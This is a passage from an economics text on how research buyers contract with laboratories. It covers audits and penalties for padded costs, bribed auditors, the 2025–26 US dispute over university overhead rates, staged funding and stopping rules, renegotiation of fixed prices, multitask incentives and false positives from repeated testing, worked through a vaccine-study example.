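Heavy penalties can save a buyer money on audits only if the research group could pay them, and many groups couldn't. Suppose a three-person group has £10,000 in reserve and makes a false claim of £40,000. If it still has the £40,000 when the auditor comes, it can lose at most £50,000, so the buyer has to audit 80 per cent of the time to deter the claim. If it has already spent the £40,000 on something it values, it can lose only its reserves, and no audit rate will deter it.

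The loss of future work is often a more effective threat. If being caught would end future contracts that the group values at £50,000, its possible loss rises to £60,000, and an audit rate of two in three is enough to deter it. The threat has little effect on a group that is about to close or whose lead researcher is about to retire.

Large penalties also worry honest contractors who keep poor records. Suppose the audit rate is 20 per cent, auditors wrongly reject 5 per cent of the honest claims they audit, and the penalty is £160,000. An honest laboratory then expects to lose £1,600 in undeserved penalties, so it will want an extra £1,600 plus a risk premium before it signs.

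The auditor may not report what she finds, either. If exposing the £40,000 claim would cost the laboratory £100,000, it would pay her up to £100,000 to stay quiet. Raising the penalty by £100,000 raises the largest bribe it would pay by the same amount. The bribe need not be cash, since an accounting firm that the laboratory chose may stay quiet to keep its client. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show that when a buyer can't commit to auditing and an auditor's independence is easily compromised, the auditor can be useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud don't help. Their analysis supports using independent outside auditors.

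### Evidence from tax returns and audits

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best measurement of spending relabelled as research. It studies a policy that gave firms large tax cuts if their research spending passed a threshold. In a 2017 summary, Chen and colleagues explain that the threshold was a percentage of sales that varied with firm size, and that some firms reached it partly by reclassifying administrative expenses as research.

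If the threshold is 4 per cent of sales, a firm with sales of 100 million yuan that spends 3.5 million on research can qualify for the whole tax cut by reporting half a million of office costs as research. An official who saw only reported research spending couldn't distinguish this firm from one that had hired more scientists. But the tax records also showed other administrative spending, which dropped suddenly for firms just above the threshold, suggesting that they had relabelled some of it as research.

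Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 per cent of reported research spending was other spending relabelled as research. They point out on VoxEU that relabelling also raises what a government pays for any increase in real research.

The percentage depends on Chen and colleagues' model of how firms behave, and it is based on how firms classified their own spending for a tax office, which had not commissioned the research. A foundation that pays for a named study can at least ask to see it. The design of the reward still matters in both settings. Chen and colleagues find that a threshold works better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common, because a firm that has already passed the threshold gains nothing by relabelling more, while a credit rewards every relabelled yuan.

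Audits of American universities have found examples of false charges, but they don't show how common such charges are. In 2008 Yale agreed to pay $7.6 million to settle allegations about federal research grants. The government alleged that some researchers had charged their entire summers to grants while doing a good deal of other work, and had moved unrelated expenses onto grants that were about to expire. Half of the settlement was a penalty. Under the formula given earlier, a penalty equal to the false claim deters cheating only if the contractor expects the government to catch at least half of such claims.

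An audit can also end without establishing the right figure. Around 1990 Paul Biddle, the US Navy's representative at Stanford University, concluded that Stanford had overcharged the government by as much as $200 million in overhead over a decade, including depreciation on a yacht. In 1994 the two sides settled for $1.2 million, and the government said it had no claim of fraud. Much of the dispute concerned agreements that earlier navy officials had signed on how to divide Stanford's costs. Biddle thought the agreements were far too generous, while Stanford said it had followed them.

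Auditors also check the costs behind fixed prices. An American contract appeals board found that McDonnell Douglas had not disclosed its actual manufacturing hours or the latest prices of the parts it bought. The board held that the government was entitled to a price reduction of $54,235.

### The American dispute over indirect costs

Since February 2025, the US government and universities have been fighting over how much overhead a research grant should cover. Each university negotiates its own overhead rate, officially called an indirect cost rate, as a percentage of a grant's eligible direct costs. *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that some universities have rates of 60 per cent or more. Any university may use the minimum rate of 15 per cent.

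The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, announced in February 2025 that it would pay all grant recipients a flat 15 per cent of eligible direct costs for overhead. The energy and defence departments and the National Science Foundation followed. On a grant with $1m of eligible direct costs, a university with a 60 per cent rate would receive $150,000 for overhead instead of $600,000.

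NIH argued that private foundations pay much lower overhead rates. But foundations often let universities charge as direct costs some items that the government counts as overhead, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. A flat rate avoids disputes over whether items such as yachts belong in overhead, and it removes any reward for inflating the overhead pool. However, like OSRD's standard rates during the war, it favours universities with low overheads. A university with an expensive animal laboratory would have to cover much of the cost from other funds.

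The courts blocked the caps, and negotiated rates did not change in 2025. On 5 January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the judgment against NIH, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reported. It found that the cap violated both a provision in Congress's funding law and NIH's own regulations. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court and dropped its appeals in the other three cases, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations. In August a judge ordered the defence department to pay $450,447 towards the universities' legal fees, because it had copied the NIH and energy caps without acknowledging that courts had already blocked them (National Law Review, *When Agencies Play Ostrich*, 2026). The department has appealed, Setty reported in October (*DOD Seeks 1st Circ. Relief Over Fee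 Award In Grant Cap Case*, 2026).

The administration has since tried a less direct approach. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed rules for federal grants that would leave the negotiated rates unchanged but tell agencies to prefer applicants with lower rates, all else being equal. According to a brief by three university associations, COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), the proposal would also disallow journal publication fees unless a statute requires them or the agency approves them in advance.

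A preference for low overhead rates may change how universities classify costs more than it changes the costs themselves. A university could lower its rate by charging a shared technician's salary directly to grants instead of including it in overhead, and the government's total bill might stay the same. If the technician recorded her time accurately, this would follow Rogerson's advice to charge costs directly. If she didn't, the dispute would shift from the overhead rate to the accuracy of her timesheets.

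Congress has barred the budget office from completing the rules before 12 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Meanwhile, individual agencies are proposing their own versions. Quinn's *Higher Ed Groups Bash ED Proposal to Allow More Grant Terminations* (2026) reports that the Education Department's version would also favour applicants with lower rates. In November more than 100 organisations wrote to Congress, complaining that such proposals evade the delay (Knott, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026). As of early November, universities still have their negotiated rates, but the 15 per cent cap remains in the president's budget request for 2027.

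### Sharing costs that may be false

Raising the contractor's share, s, makes both padding and waste less profitable. A false claim of £40,000 brings in £20,000 at a share of one half, and nothing at a fixed price. With perfect audits and a penalty of £60,000, the audit rate needed to deter padding falls from 40 per cent under reimbursement to 25 per cent at a half share and 12 per cent at a share of 0.8.

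The illustrative project shows how far the buyer should go. Suppose the contractor can report y more than it spent, and that hiding this costs it y²/(2c) in trouble and expected penalties. A larger c means that false claims are easier to hide. The contractor pads until y = c(1 − s). A buyer that foresees the padding lowers the fixed payment to offset it, but still ends up compensating the contractor for the trouble of hiding it. The best share becomes

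s* = (k + c)/(k + c + rσ²)

With perfect auditing, c is zero and the best share is still 0.31. If c is 0.1, the best share rises to 0.40. The contractor then pads its costs by £60,000 instead of the £100,000 under reimbursement, and the buyer expects to pay £990,000 instead of £1.05m. The best share approaches one as false claims become very easy to hide.

Laffont and Tirole (1992), in *Cost Padding, Auditing and Collusion*, find the same ordering. If nobody audits for padding, the buyer has to use a fixed price. If audits are imperfect, the buyer should give stronger incentives than if they were perfect. When auditors take bribes, making the contractor bear a larger share of costs has two effects. It leaves less padding to hide, but it also gives the contractor higher rents to protect, so the contractor will pay more to suppress evidence. Bribery can therefore raise or lower the best share.

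Sharing also makes audits less valuable. In the illustrative project, eliminating padding is worth £50,000 to a buyer who reimburses everything, but only about £21,000 to one who chooses the best share. An audit system costing £30,000 would be worth having only for the first buyer.

Lowering the fixed payment to allow for padding penalises honest contractors, who don't recover the difference by padding. At a share of 0.4, the buyer would cut the payment by £18,000. An honest laboratory that was only just willing to sign before the cut would then refuse, leaving the buyer with the laboratories that pad.

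Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, already shares costs. Since 2002 it has generally paid 80 per cent of the full cost of the research it supports, according to RAND's *Modelling changes to UKRI's Full Economic Costing policy* (2026), so s is about 0.2. But a university whose project costs £1.0m could recover the whole amount by reporting £1.25m. The exploratory study suggests that a lower rate might deter smaller or less research-intensive universities from applying, while leading ones would mostly keep applying because the grants bring prestige. A funder that raised s to discourage padding might therefore lose some applicants.

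Even a fairly large share doesn't remove the overhead problem. In the example with two projects, a share of 0.31 on the vaccine study makes the useless technicians unprofitable, because the laboratory spends £100,000 on them and recovers only £90,000. But the laboratory still ends up about £19,000 better off if it uses its own staff for the sample analysis, even though they cost £10,000 more than the outside firm.

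Raising the share of costs a laboratory bears on one contract can also encourage it to move costs to another. If the laboratory moves £10,000 of staff time from a contract with a share of 0.5 to one that repays all costs, it gains £5,000. If the first buyer raises the share to 0.8, the gain rises to £8,000. The first contract will appear to cost less, but the second buyer will pay the £10,000.

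## Paying in stages and changing the plan

In the examples so far, the buyer wants the whole project and only has to decide how to pay for it. But research often shows along the way whether it is worth continuing. A buyer who pays in stages can stop when the prospects become poor, or change the plan when a better one appears. However, the contractor usually learns about the prospects first, and earns money for as long as the work lasts.

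### When to give up

Suppose the foundation asks a laboratory to look for a single cause of the vaccine failures, and there is a 50 per cent chance that one exists. If it does, each month's work has a 20 per cent chance of finding it. A month's work costs £100,000, and finding the cause would be worth £3m to the foundation. The example assumes that neither side minds risk or cares how soon money arrives.

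If 50 of 100 such questions have an answer and laboratories find ten of those answers in the first month, 40 of the remaining 90 questions have an answer. The chance that an unsolved question has an answer has then fallen from 50 to 44 per cent. After a second month, in which laboratories find eight more answers, it is 32 out of 82, or 39 per cent.

| Month | Chance that an answer exists | Chance of finding it this month | Expected benefit of the month |
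|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.0% | £300,000 |
| 2 | 44% | 8.9% | £267,000 |
| 4 | 34% | 6.8% | £203,000 |
| 5 | 29% | 5.8% | £174,000 |
| 8 | 17% | 3.5% | £104,000 |
| 9 | 14% | 2.9% | £86,000 |

The foundation should pay for eight months at most, because the eighth month is only just worth its cost and the ninth is not. It will then get its answer 42 per cent of the time. On average, it will spend £608,000 and make a net gain of £640,000. It will also give up on about one in six of the questions that had an answer. When deciding whether to pay for a ninth month, the foundation should ignore the £800,000 it has already spent.

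### Money the laboratory could keep

Now suppose the laboratory could pocket each month's £100,000 without the foundation noticing. Bergemann and Hege analysed this problem for investors and entrepreneurs in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning* (1997), and the vaccine example follows their model.

The foundation can make honest work worthwhile for the laboratory by promising a bonus for success. In the first month, work has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, so the bonus has to be £1m to match the £100,000 that the laboratory could otherwise keep. By the fourth month it has to be £1.48m. In every month the bonus costs the foundation £100,000 on average, on top of the £100,000 for the work itself, so a month is worth funding only if its expected benefit is at least £200,000. The fourth month is the last to meet this test, so the limit falls from eight months to four.

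Even four months is optimistic, because the calculation treats each month as if it were the laboratory's last. Suppose the contract runs for two months, with a bonus of £1.125m for success in the second. A laboratory that keeps the first month's money without doing the work gains £100,000. Its failure that month isn't evidence against the project, so it still puts the odds at 50 per cent, and the second month's bonus is worth £112,500 to it. That makes £212,500 in total. An honest laboratory expects only £90,000 from the second month, partly because it may already have succeeded. The first month's bonus has to make up the £122,500 difference, so it must be £1.225m.

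A longer contract lets the laboratory gain more by dragging out the work, so the foundation has to pay more to prevent delays.

| Length of contract | Chance of an answer | Expected gain before bonuses | Expected bonuses | Left for the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | £200,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 2 months | 18% | £350,000 | £213,000 | £138,000 |
| 3 months | 24% | £460,000 | £341,000 | £119,000 |
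| 4 months | 30% | £538,000 | £488,000 | £50,000 |
| 5 months | 34% | £590,000 | £660,000 | −£70,000 |
| 8 months | 42% | £640,000 | £1,392,000 | −£752,000 |

A foundation that wants the largest gain for itself would offer only two months. In Bergemann and Hege's model, investors compete for the project, so the entrepreneur receives the whole gain. On that assumption, the search could last four months and part of a fifth. They show that a long-term contract allows a longer search than month-by-month funding, because the investor can accept losses near the end in return for early profits. The search may still end too early, and they suggest that monitoring the entrepreneur, or occasionally replacing her, can extend it.

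This analysis also applies if the laboratory steals nothing but its researchers spend the month on a paper for another project, or work less hard. But a laboratory that valued the answer at £1m for its own sake would need no bonus for a one-month contract, so the figures are probably too pessimistic for researchers who badly want to solve the problem.

### Why watching may not help

Suppose the foundation can see that the laboratory wasted a month but could never prove it. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, show that seeing the waste can make matters worse. Nobody learns anything from a wasted month, so the question looks as promising as before and the foundation is willing to pay for another month, which the laboratory can also waste. At an interest rate of 1 per cent a month, the chance to pocket £100,000 every month forever is worth £10m, more than three times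 the value of the answer.

The only remedy is to release money more slowly, which makes waiting less attractive. At that interest rate, their formula implies that the foundation could fund the search at only a fifth of full speed, even if both sides were certain an answer existed.

A foundation that can't observe the laboratory's work assumes that the work is being done. It grows more pessimistic each month and eventually stops funding, whatever the laboratory really did, so its ignorance helps it keep to a deadline. In 2001 Bergemann and Hege concluded that this advantage always outweighs the disadvantage of being less well informed. The abstract of the final version, published under the same title (Bergemann and Hege 2005), more cautiously describes a trade-off. Either way, a buyer who can commit to a deadline in advance doesn't need to be ignorant to keep it.

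### Able and less able researchers

The right time to stop also depends on how good the laboratory is, though better laboratories shouldn't always get more time. If a laboratory had a 10 per cent chance each month of finding the answer, assuming there is one, it should stop after seven months. At 20 per cent it should stop after eight, but at 40 per cent it should stop after five, because five months without success at a laboratory that good is strong evidence that no answer exists.

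Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study a buyer who can see neither the researcher's ability nor her effort. The buyer does best to offer two contracts. The one meant for able researchers lasts for the efficient time, while the other usually ends too soon. A laboratory with a 10 per cent monthly chance of success needs a first-month bonus of £1m to expect £100,000. A laboratory with a 20 per cent chance could expect £200,000 from the same bonus by posing as the weaker one. Every month in the weaker laboratory's contract adds to this temptation, so the buyer ends that contract early. If the buyer could see either ability or effort, both types of researcher would work for the efficient time.

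In the contract that Halac and colleagues derive for the less able researcher, the bonus rises until the deadline. In the two-month example above, the bonus fell from £1.225m to £1.125m, because a laboratory that succeeds in the first month gives up the second month's £100,000 of funding. The researcher in Halac and colleagues' model bears the cost of her own effort and has no funding to lose by succeeding early, so her bonus rises to keep her working as she grows more pessimistic.

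In their main model, the buyer can also charge the researcher a fee at the start. A publisher does something similar when it pays an author an advance and demands it back if the book never arrives. The vaccine laboratory, with reserves of £100,000, could not pay a large fee, and it would probably have spent an advance long before the foundation asked for it back.

### Asking the laboratory how it is getting on

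In the examples so far, the laboratory has either found the answer or found nothing. Most research has intermediate steps, and often only the researchers know whether they have completed one. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) analyses a project that needs two breakthroughs, of which the buyer can verify only the second. Suppose the vaccine laboratory must first identify the immune response that fails and then build a test that proves it.

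If the foundation sets a single deadline of twenty-four months, a laboratory that has made no progress by month eighteen will see little hope of finishing and may start spending the money on something else. If the foundation instead threatens to cancel unless the first step is complete by month twelve, every laboratory will claim to have completed it.

The best contract in their model guarantees funding up to a soft deadline, say month twelve, when the foundation asks about progress. A laboratory that reports a breakthrough gets a short, firm deadline for the rest. A laboratory that reports none goes on probation, and the foundation may cancel at any moment until the laboratory reports progress. The foundation can do this by secretly picking a cancellation date beforehand. A laboratory has no reason to report a breakthrough it hasn't made, because it would then have to make two in the time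 allowed for one. Hiding a real breakthrough would risk cancellation, so it has no reason to do that either.

This scheme is hard for the buyer to follow through on. Both sides in Green and Taylor's model know from the start that the project is worth finishing, so every cancellation gives up something valuable just to keep the threat believable. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues found a similar lottery in a model of projects that suffer setbacks. After a late setback, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling and extending, so a project can run far past its schedule and still be cancelled. A sponsor that can't commit to the lottery gives the contractor more time, as most real sponsors probably would.

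Green and Taylor found that a buyer gains from dividing a project into two phases, even if only the contractor can tell when the first has ended. The buyer also gains if the first phase is moderately harder than the second, or if reporting progress takes a little effort, so some paperwork may be useful apart from the information it provides.

They see traces of their scheme in existing grants. The ALS Association, which funds research on motor neurone disease, pays for later years of a grant only after it receives a satisfactory annual report. NIH has warned researchers, without saying exactly what would happen, that an extremely late report puts their funding at risk. This resembles a soft deadline more than a hard one.

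### Findings that researchers keep to themselves

A private finding may show that a project is promising, as well as how far it has got. A laboratory would lose by reporting good news of this kind, because the foundation would want the work to continue but could offer a smaller bonus. A laboratory whose effort costs it £100,000 a month needs a bonus of at least £1m when it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an answer exists, but only £500,000 when it knows that one exists.

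Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, shows that the buyer gains nothing by making pay depend on researchers' reports of their findings. The best contract pays only for success, with bonuses that depend on when it comes. The bonuses start high and rise during a research stage, then drop to a low, constant level. At that point, researchers who have seen nothing promising stop work, while those who know the project is good continue. The same contract would be best even if researchers could prove their findings, because they could still hide them.

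Li compares this with NIH's practice of setting the amount for each year of a grant at the start and using annual reports to decide whether to continue. In its notice on 2026 awards, NIH says it will generally pay continuing grants at the level it originally committed to. As in Li's contract, the amounts don't depend on what the reports contain.

The contract would be harder to use for the vaccine study. In Li's model, the researcher bears the cost of working, so she chooses to stop if she has no good news when the bonus drops. In the vaccine study, the foundation pays the laboratory's salaries, so a laboratory with no good news has a strong incentive to continue. To rely on Li's result, the foundation would need a contractor that could pay for the later stage itself and recover the money from the bonus.

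### When both sides can see the progress

A software team's backlog or a drug trial's interim results may show both sides how much of a project remains. In *Optimal Project Management*, Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026) model a project whose visible progress fluctuates randomly. A risk-averse contractor can advance the project through effort the buyer can't see, and the buyer abandons the project if it falls too far behind.

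Motivating effort is expensive when the buyer can't see it, so the buyer gives up after smaller setbacks than it otherwise would and chooses a less ambitious goal. For the vaccine study, a less ambitious goal might be to find out why the vaccine fails in one age group instead of in all children.

The buyer can also abandon an approach and pay to start again with another. Bonatti and colleagues find that the buyer may restart too often when a fresh start would bring the project close to its goal, since restarting replaces some of the expensive effort, and too rarely when it would leave most of the work to do.

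Short contracts work well in their main model. The buyer can use a series of them, each with a simple reward for progress, and neither side has to make promises about the future. Bergemann and Hege reached the opposite conclusion because the entrepreneur in their model has no money and can hide whether she has invested at all. A foundation that can observe measures of progress and hires a financially secure contractor therefore has much less need for a long commitment.

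In another version of the model, the contractor can work faster by taking risks that might destroy the project. The buyer accepts those risks while the goal is far away, and penalises the contractor for a disaster only once the project is close to success.

### Tolerating early failure

Gustavo Manso had already made a broader case for tolerating early failure in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, a researcher can use a method she knows or try a new one that may turn out better. Early failure is more likely with the new method, so a contract that rewards every success steers her towards the familiar one.

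Suppose the familiar method has a 50 per cent chance of success in any year. A new method has a 30 per cent chance in its first year and, if it succeeds then, an 80 per cent chance in each later year. If it fails in the first year, the laboratory goes back to the familiar method. Over a two-year contract, the familiar method yields an average of 1.0 successes and the new one 0.89, so a laboratory that earns a bonus for each success will avoid the new method. The foundation may still want the laboratory to try it, because over four years the new method yields an average of 2.07 successes and the familiar one 2.0.

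If the foundation pays only for success in the second year, the laboratory has a 59 per cent chance of a bonus with the new method and 50 per cent with the familiar one, so it tries the new method. If the foundation also ends the contract after a failure in the first year, the chances fall to 24 per cent with the new method and 25 per cent with the familiar one, so the laboratory uses the familiar one.

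Tolerating early failure also protects a laboratory that did nothing in the first year, since it too would have failed. It would then have a 50 per cent chance of the second-year bonus, against 59 per cent for one that had experimented. If a year of experimenting costs the laboratory £9,000 in unpaid effort, the bonus has to be at least £100,000 to make experimenting worthwhile. Manso's contract therefore combines tolerance of early failure with a large reward for later success. A buyer who copied only the tolerance would face the diversion problem again.

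In a later laboratory experiment, Florian Ederer and Manso asked people to run a simulated lemonade business under different pay schemes. Those whose pay depended only on profits in the second half explored more and were more likely to find the best strategy than those who earned a share of all their profits or a fixed wage. The threat of early termination reduced exploration.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among working scientists. They compared biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with similar researchers who relied on NIH grants. HHMI appointed people for five years instead of approving particular projects, let them change direction, and was fairly forgiving at the first review. It gave those it didn't renew a further period of funding to wind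 down. NIH grants were typically shorter, funded a specified project and were harder to renew after disappointing results.

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the prizewinners so that their records before the appointments resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of publications by 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent of papers by 96 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work. The increase in these little-cited papers makes it less likely that HHMI simply picked people who were about to do well, and fits the idea that the scientists took more risks.

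HHMI chose its investigators and may still have seen promise in them that publication records don't show, which no weighting on past records can correct for. It also gave them generous funding, prestige and detailed feedback along with the longer horizon. The comparison can't separate the effects of these, so a foundation that only lengthened its grants might see a much smaller effect. All the scientists in the study were also already exceptional. A funder risks little by being tolerant when it supports people who would work hard anyway, but the study doesn't show how tolerance would work with contractors who might take the money and do very little.

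### Why changes cause fights

Even a successful project may need a new plan. A change is fairly simple under cost reimbursement, since the laboratory does the extra work and sends the bill. Under a fixed price, the two sides have to agree on a new price, and by then the foundation can't easily hire anyone else.

Suppose the vaccine laboratory finds that an extra experiment would be worth £200,000 to the foundation. The experiment will cost either £50,000 or £150,000. The laboratory knows which, but the foundation considers the two equally likely. As in the earlier fixed-price example with two possible costs, the foundation does better with the low offer. Offering £50,000 gains it £75,000 on average, while offering £150,000 gains it £50,000 for certain. But the laboratory will refuse the low offer if the experiment costs £150,000, so half the time a worthwhile experiment doesn't happen. If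 the foundation instead reimbursed the laboratory's costs, and the accounts were honest, the experiment would always happen and the foundation would gain £100,000 on average.

Each such change leaves the foundation £25,000 worse off under a fixed price than under reimbursement. In the illustrative project with a standard deviation of £100,000, a fixed price saved the buyer £75,000, so three changes would cancel the saving, even before counting legal fees and lost time.

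In the construction model that Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis published in 2001, described under cost sharing, such bargaining makes cost reimbursement the better choice for complex projects. For a simple project, a complete design is cheap and changes are rare, so a fixed price works well. A fixed price therefore requires a more complete plan than cost reimbursement does. A foundation that insists on a fixed price for exploratory research should expect either a very expensive plan or many disputes.

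Keith Crocker and Kenneth Reynolds found a related pattern in the US Air Force's purchases of fighter engines from Pratt & Whitney and General Electric (*The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, 1993). The Air Force left more of the price open when the technology was newer or delivery was further away. It fixed prices more firmly when it had reason to expect a contractor to exploit the gaps, such as a history of disputes. This suggests that the Air Force weighed the cost of writing a complete contract against the cost of later disputes. But the study explains which contracts the parties chose, so it can't show how much money those choices saved.

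In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014), Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Tadelis studied the cost of such changes in California highway paving contracts, where the state pays an agreed price per unit of work and negotiates over changes. Contractors that expect costly changes raise their bids to cover them. From the bids and the changes that followed, the researchers estimated that the costs of adapting contracts made up 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid, far more than the contractors' profit from market power and private information.

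On a £1.0m project, the same percentages would come to between £75,000 and £140,000. The figure for research could be higher, because research plans change more often than plans for roadworks, or lower, because a laboratory that hopes for another grant may haggle less than a paving firm. No comparable estimate exists for research.

### Fixed prices for small pieces

A buyer can try to get the benefits of both contracts by dividing the research into small pieces and agreeing a fixed price for each one just before it starts. The two sides can change the plan between pieces, before they agree the next price, and the buyer can stop then without breaking a promise. NASA similarly divided the work in its cargo programme into steps and paid for each one, but it agreed the steps and payments in advance.

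*Relational investments and contractual choices for diverse engineering designs*, by Gosling, Hewlett and Naim (2022), offers some support for the theory about costly changes. In their case studies, bespoke designs, which needed research and development for a particular client, turned out well either on cost-plus contracts or on fixed prices for "bite-sized pieces". Fixed prices also suited off-the-shelf designs, but designs that adapted existing codes and standards to a new purpose did badly on them and better with a target cost. A handful of engineering cases can't separate the effect of the contract from the effects of other differences between the projects.

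Splitting the project into small pieces can also lower the risk premium. If the illustrative project's cost has a standard deviation of £300,000 and the parties fix the whole price at the start, the contractor needs £1.125m. If most of the uncertainty is about which experiments will be necessary, and the parties price each experiment only once they know they need it, the contractor might face a standard deviation of only £100,000 over the whole project. If it saved as much as before, it would then accept an average total of £925,000. The buyer takes on the rest of the uncertainty, which it can bear more easily. Splitting the project achieves much less if most surprises happen within the experiments.

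The contractor may not cut its costs as much as before, however. Suppose a laboratory could save £10,000 on each of ten pieces of work by reorganising, which would take effort worth £25,000. With one fixed price for the whole project, it would gain £75,000. If the foundation notices the lower cost and cuts the price of every later piece, the laboratory keeps only the first £10,000, so it won't reorganise. The foundation could promise not to use what it learns, but it would then overpay whenever a later piece turned out to be easy. Ten negotiations also take time, and after the first few pieces the laboratory will know far more about the project than any rival that might replace it.

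Each piece also needs a product that the buyer can check, like the vaccine study's new blood test. A month's search for the cause of vaccine failure is a poor piece, even at a modest fixed price of £100,000, because the laboratory could keep the money without searching and report that it found nothing. The foundation could ask for a written analysis of each hypothesis, but the laboratory may write a passable one with little work, and may sometimes pass a more demanding test by luck. The foundation still does better to reimburse the costs of the search, but it should also set a date for stopping.

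## Paying for results that are hard to judge

Suppose the foundation pays the vaccine laboratory a bonus for every experiment it completes. The foundation can count experiments but can't see how carefully the lead researcher thinks about what they mean, so the laboratory will probably run more experiments and the researcher will think less carefully about them.

### Work that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that a buyer may do best to pay a flat sum when it can measure only some parts of a job, because rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. A fixed price raises a version of this problem, because the contractor keeps any savings but earns nothing extra for quality.

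Suppose the lead researcher is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The foundation values a week's work at £10 × hours spent on experiments × hours spent interpreting them, so if she spends 20 hours on each, the week is worth £4,000. If the foundation adds a bonus of £5 for every hour's worth of experiments, she moves all her time to experiments and perhaps works 45 hours, but the week is worth nothing because nobody has interpreted the results. A £1 bonus would also move all her time to experiments. Even a researcher who didn't mind risk would respond this way, so the foundation should pay only her salary.

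In practice the tasks are rarely such close substitutes. Leaving risk aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per hour of measured work comes to

B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the buyer of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. d is the number of hours lost from unmeasured work for each hour the reward adds to measured work. Suppose another hour of experiments is worth £100 and another hour of interpretation is worth £150. If d is zero, the reward should be £100. If d is 0.5, it should be £25, and if d is two-thirds, it should be zero. But if running experiments makes interpretation easier, d is negative, and the foundation should pay more than £100.

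A flat payment works only if the researcher will do useful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will divide their working time among tasks as the buyer asks. This seems plausible for a scientist who is curious about vaccines. But a contractor that works only for a bonus will do nothing for a flat payment, so the foundation may prefer to offer a bonus even if it distorts the contractor's effort.

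The foundation can also give the two tasks to different people, paying a sequencing company for each sample and a researcher a salary to interpret the results. The reward for samples would then no longer draw effort away from interpretation. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a buyer should separate tasks this way even when the workers are equally able. They also argue for tighter limits on outside work when performance is hard to measure. The sequencing company can serve other clients because payment per sample still gives it a reason to do the foundation's work. A salaried researcher with a paid consultancy on the side may neglect the study.

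The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. Electronics companies that found it hard to measure each person's sales were more likely to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents. The two economists also use their theory to explain why home improvement contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners can't specify good workmanship, so a builder might sacrifice it to earn the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners often change the plans, which would void the deadline. Research plans change too, so a research contract without bonuses doesn't by itself show that the buyer feared distorted effort.

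### Tests that bad ideas pass

A buyer who wants results instead of activity could pay for each idea that passes a test. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and the test passes 80 per cent of good ideas and 5 per cent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 80 good ones and 45 bad ones pass, so 64 per cent of the ideas that pass are good. Suppose instead that the laboratory may test each idea ten times and report only one result. Almost every good idea will pass at least once, but so will 40 per cent of the bad ones.

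| Procedure | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |
| Ten tries, one reported | 100 of 100 | 361 of 900 | 22% |
| Ten tries, then one test by another laboratory | 80 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 82% |

The laboratory can bring the figure down to 22 per cent without falsifying anything. The foundation could insist on seeing all ten results, but it would have to know that the laboratory hadn't run an eleventh. Testing by another laboratory is safer, but here it means repeating 461 tests and losing 20 of the good ideas.

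A bonus can also make it profitable for a laboratory to test ideas it knows are bad. If a test costs £400, a pass earns £10,000, and a bad idea has a 5% chance of passing, then testing a bad idea brings in £500 on average, which is £100 more than it costs. If the laboratory may repeat tests, it will keep testing a bad idea until it passes.

*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in companies whose engineers propose new product features. A feature goes live if it passes a noisy experiment, and the engineer knows more than the company about how good the feature is. The company can pay the engineer a bonus for each feature that goes live, a share of the feature's long-run value, or both. If the feature turns out to be harmful, the engineer pays a share of the loss, up to a limit.

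A simpler example shows how these payments work. Suppose a good idea that passes is worth £20,000 to the buyer, and a bad idea that passes does £100,000 of damage. Each test costs the laboratory £400 and the buyer £1,600. If the laboratory thinks an idea has a chance q of being good, the average gain from testing it once is

0.8 × 20,000 × q − 0.05 × 100,000 × (1 − q) − 2,000

This is positive if q is above one-third, so the buyer wants the laboratory to test only ideas with at least that chance.

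| What the laboratory receives | Lowest chance of being good at which it will test |
|---|---|
| £10,000 for each pass | None: it tests everything |
| 20% of long-run value, with no limit on losses | 33% |
| 20% of long-run value, with losses limited to £5,000 | 19% |
| 5% of long-run value, with the same limit | 62% |
| 5% of long-run value, the same limit, and £1,000 for each pass | 33% |

The laboratory pays a fifth of the cost of testing, so a fifth of the long-run value gives it a fifth of the overall gain or loss, and it makes the choice the buyer wants. But its share of £100,000 in damage would be £20,000. If it can lose only £5,000, it will test some ideas that lose money on average, because the buyer bears the rest. Cutting its share to 5 per cent keeps its possible loss within the limit, but it then needs the bonus as well, because the smaller share alone is too little to make many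 worthwhile ideas worth testing.

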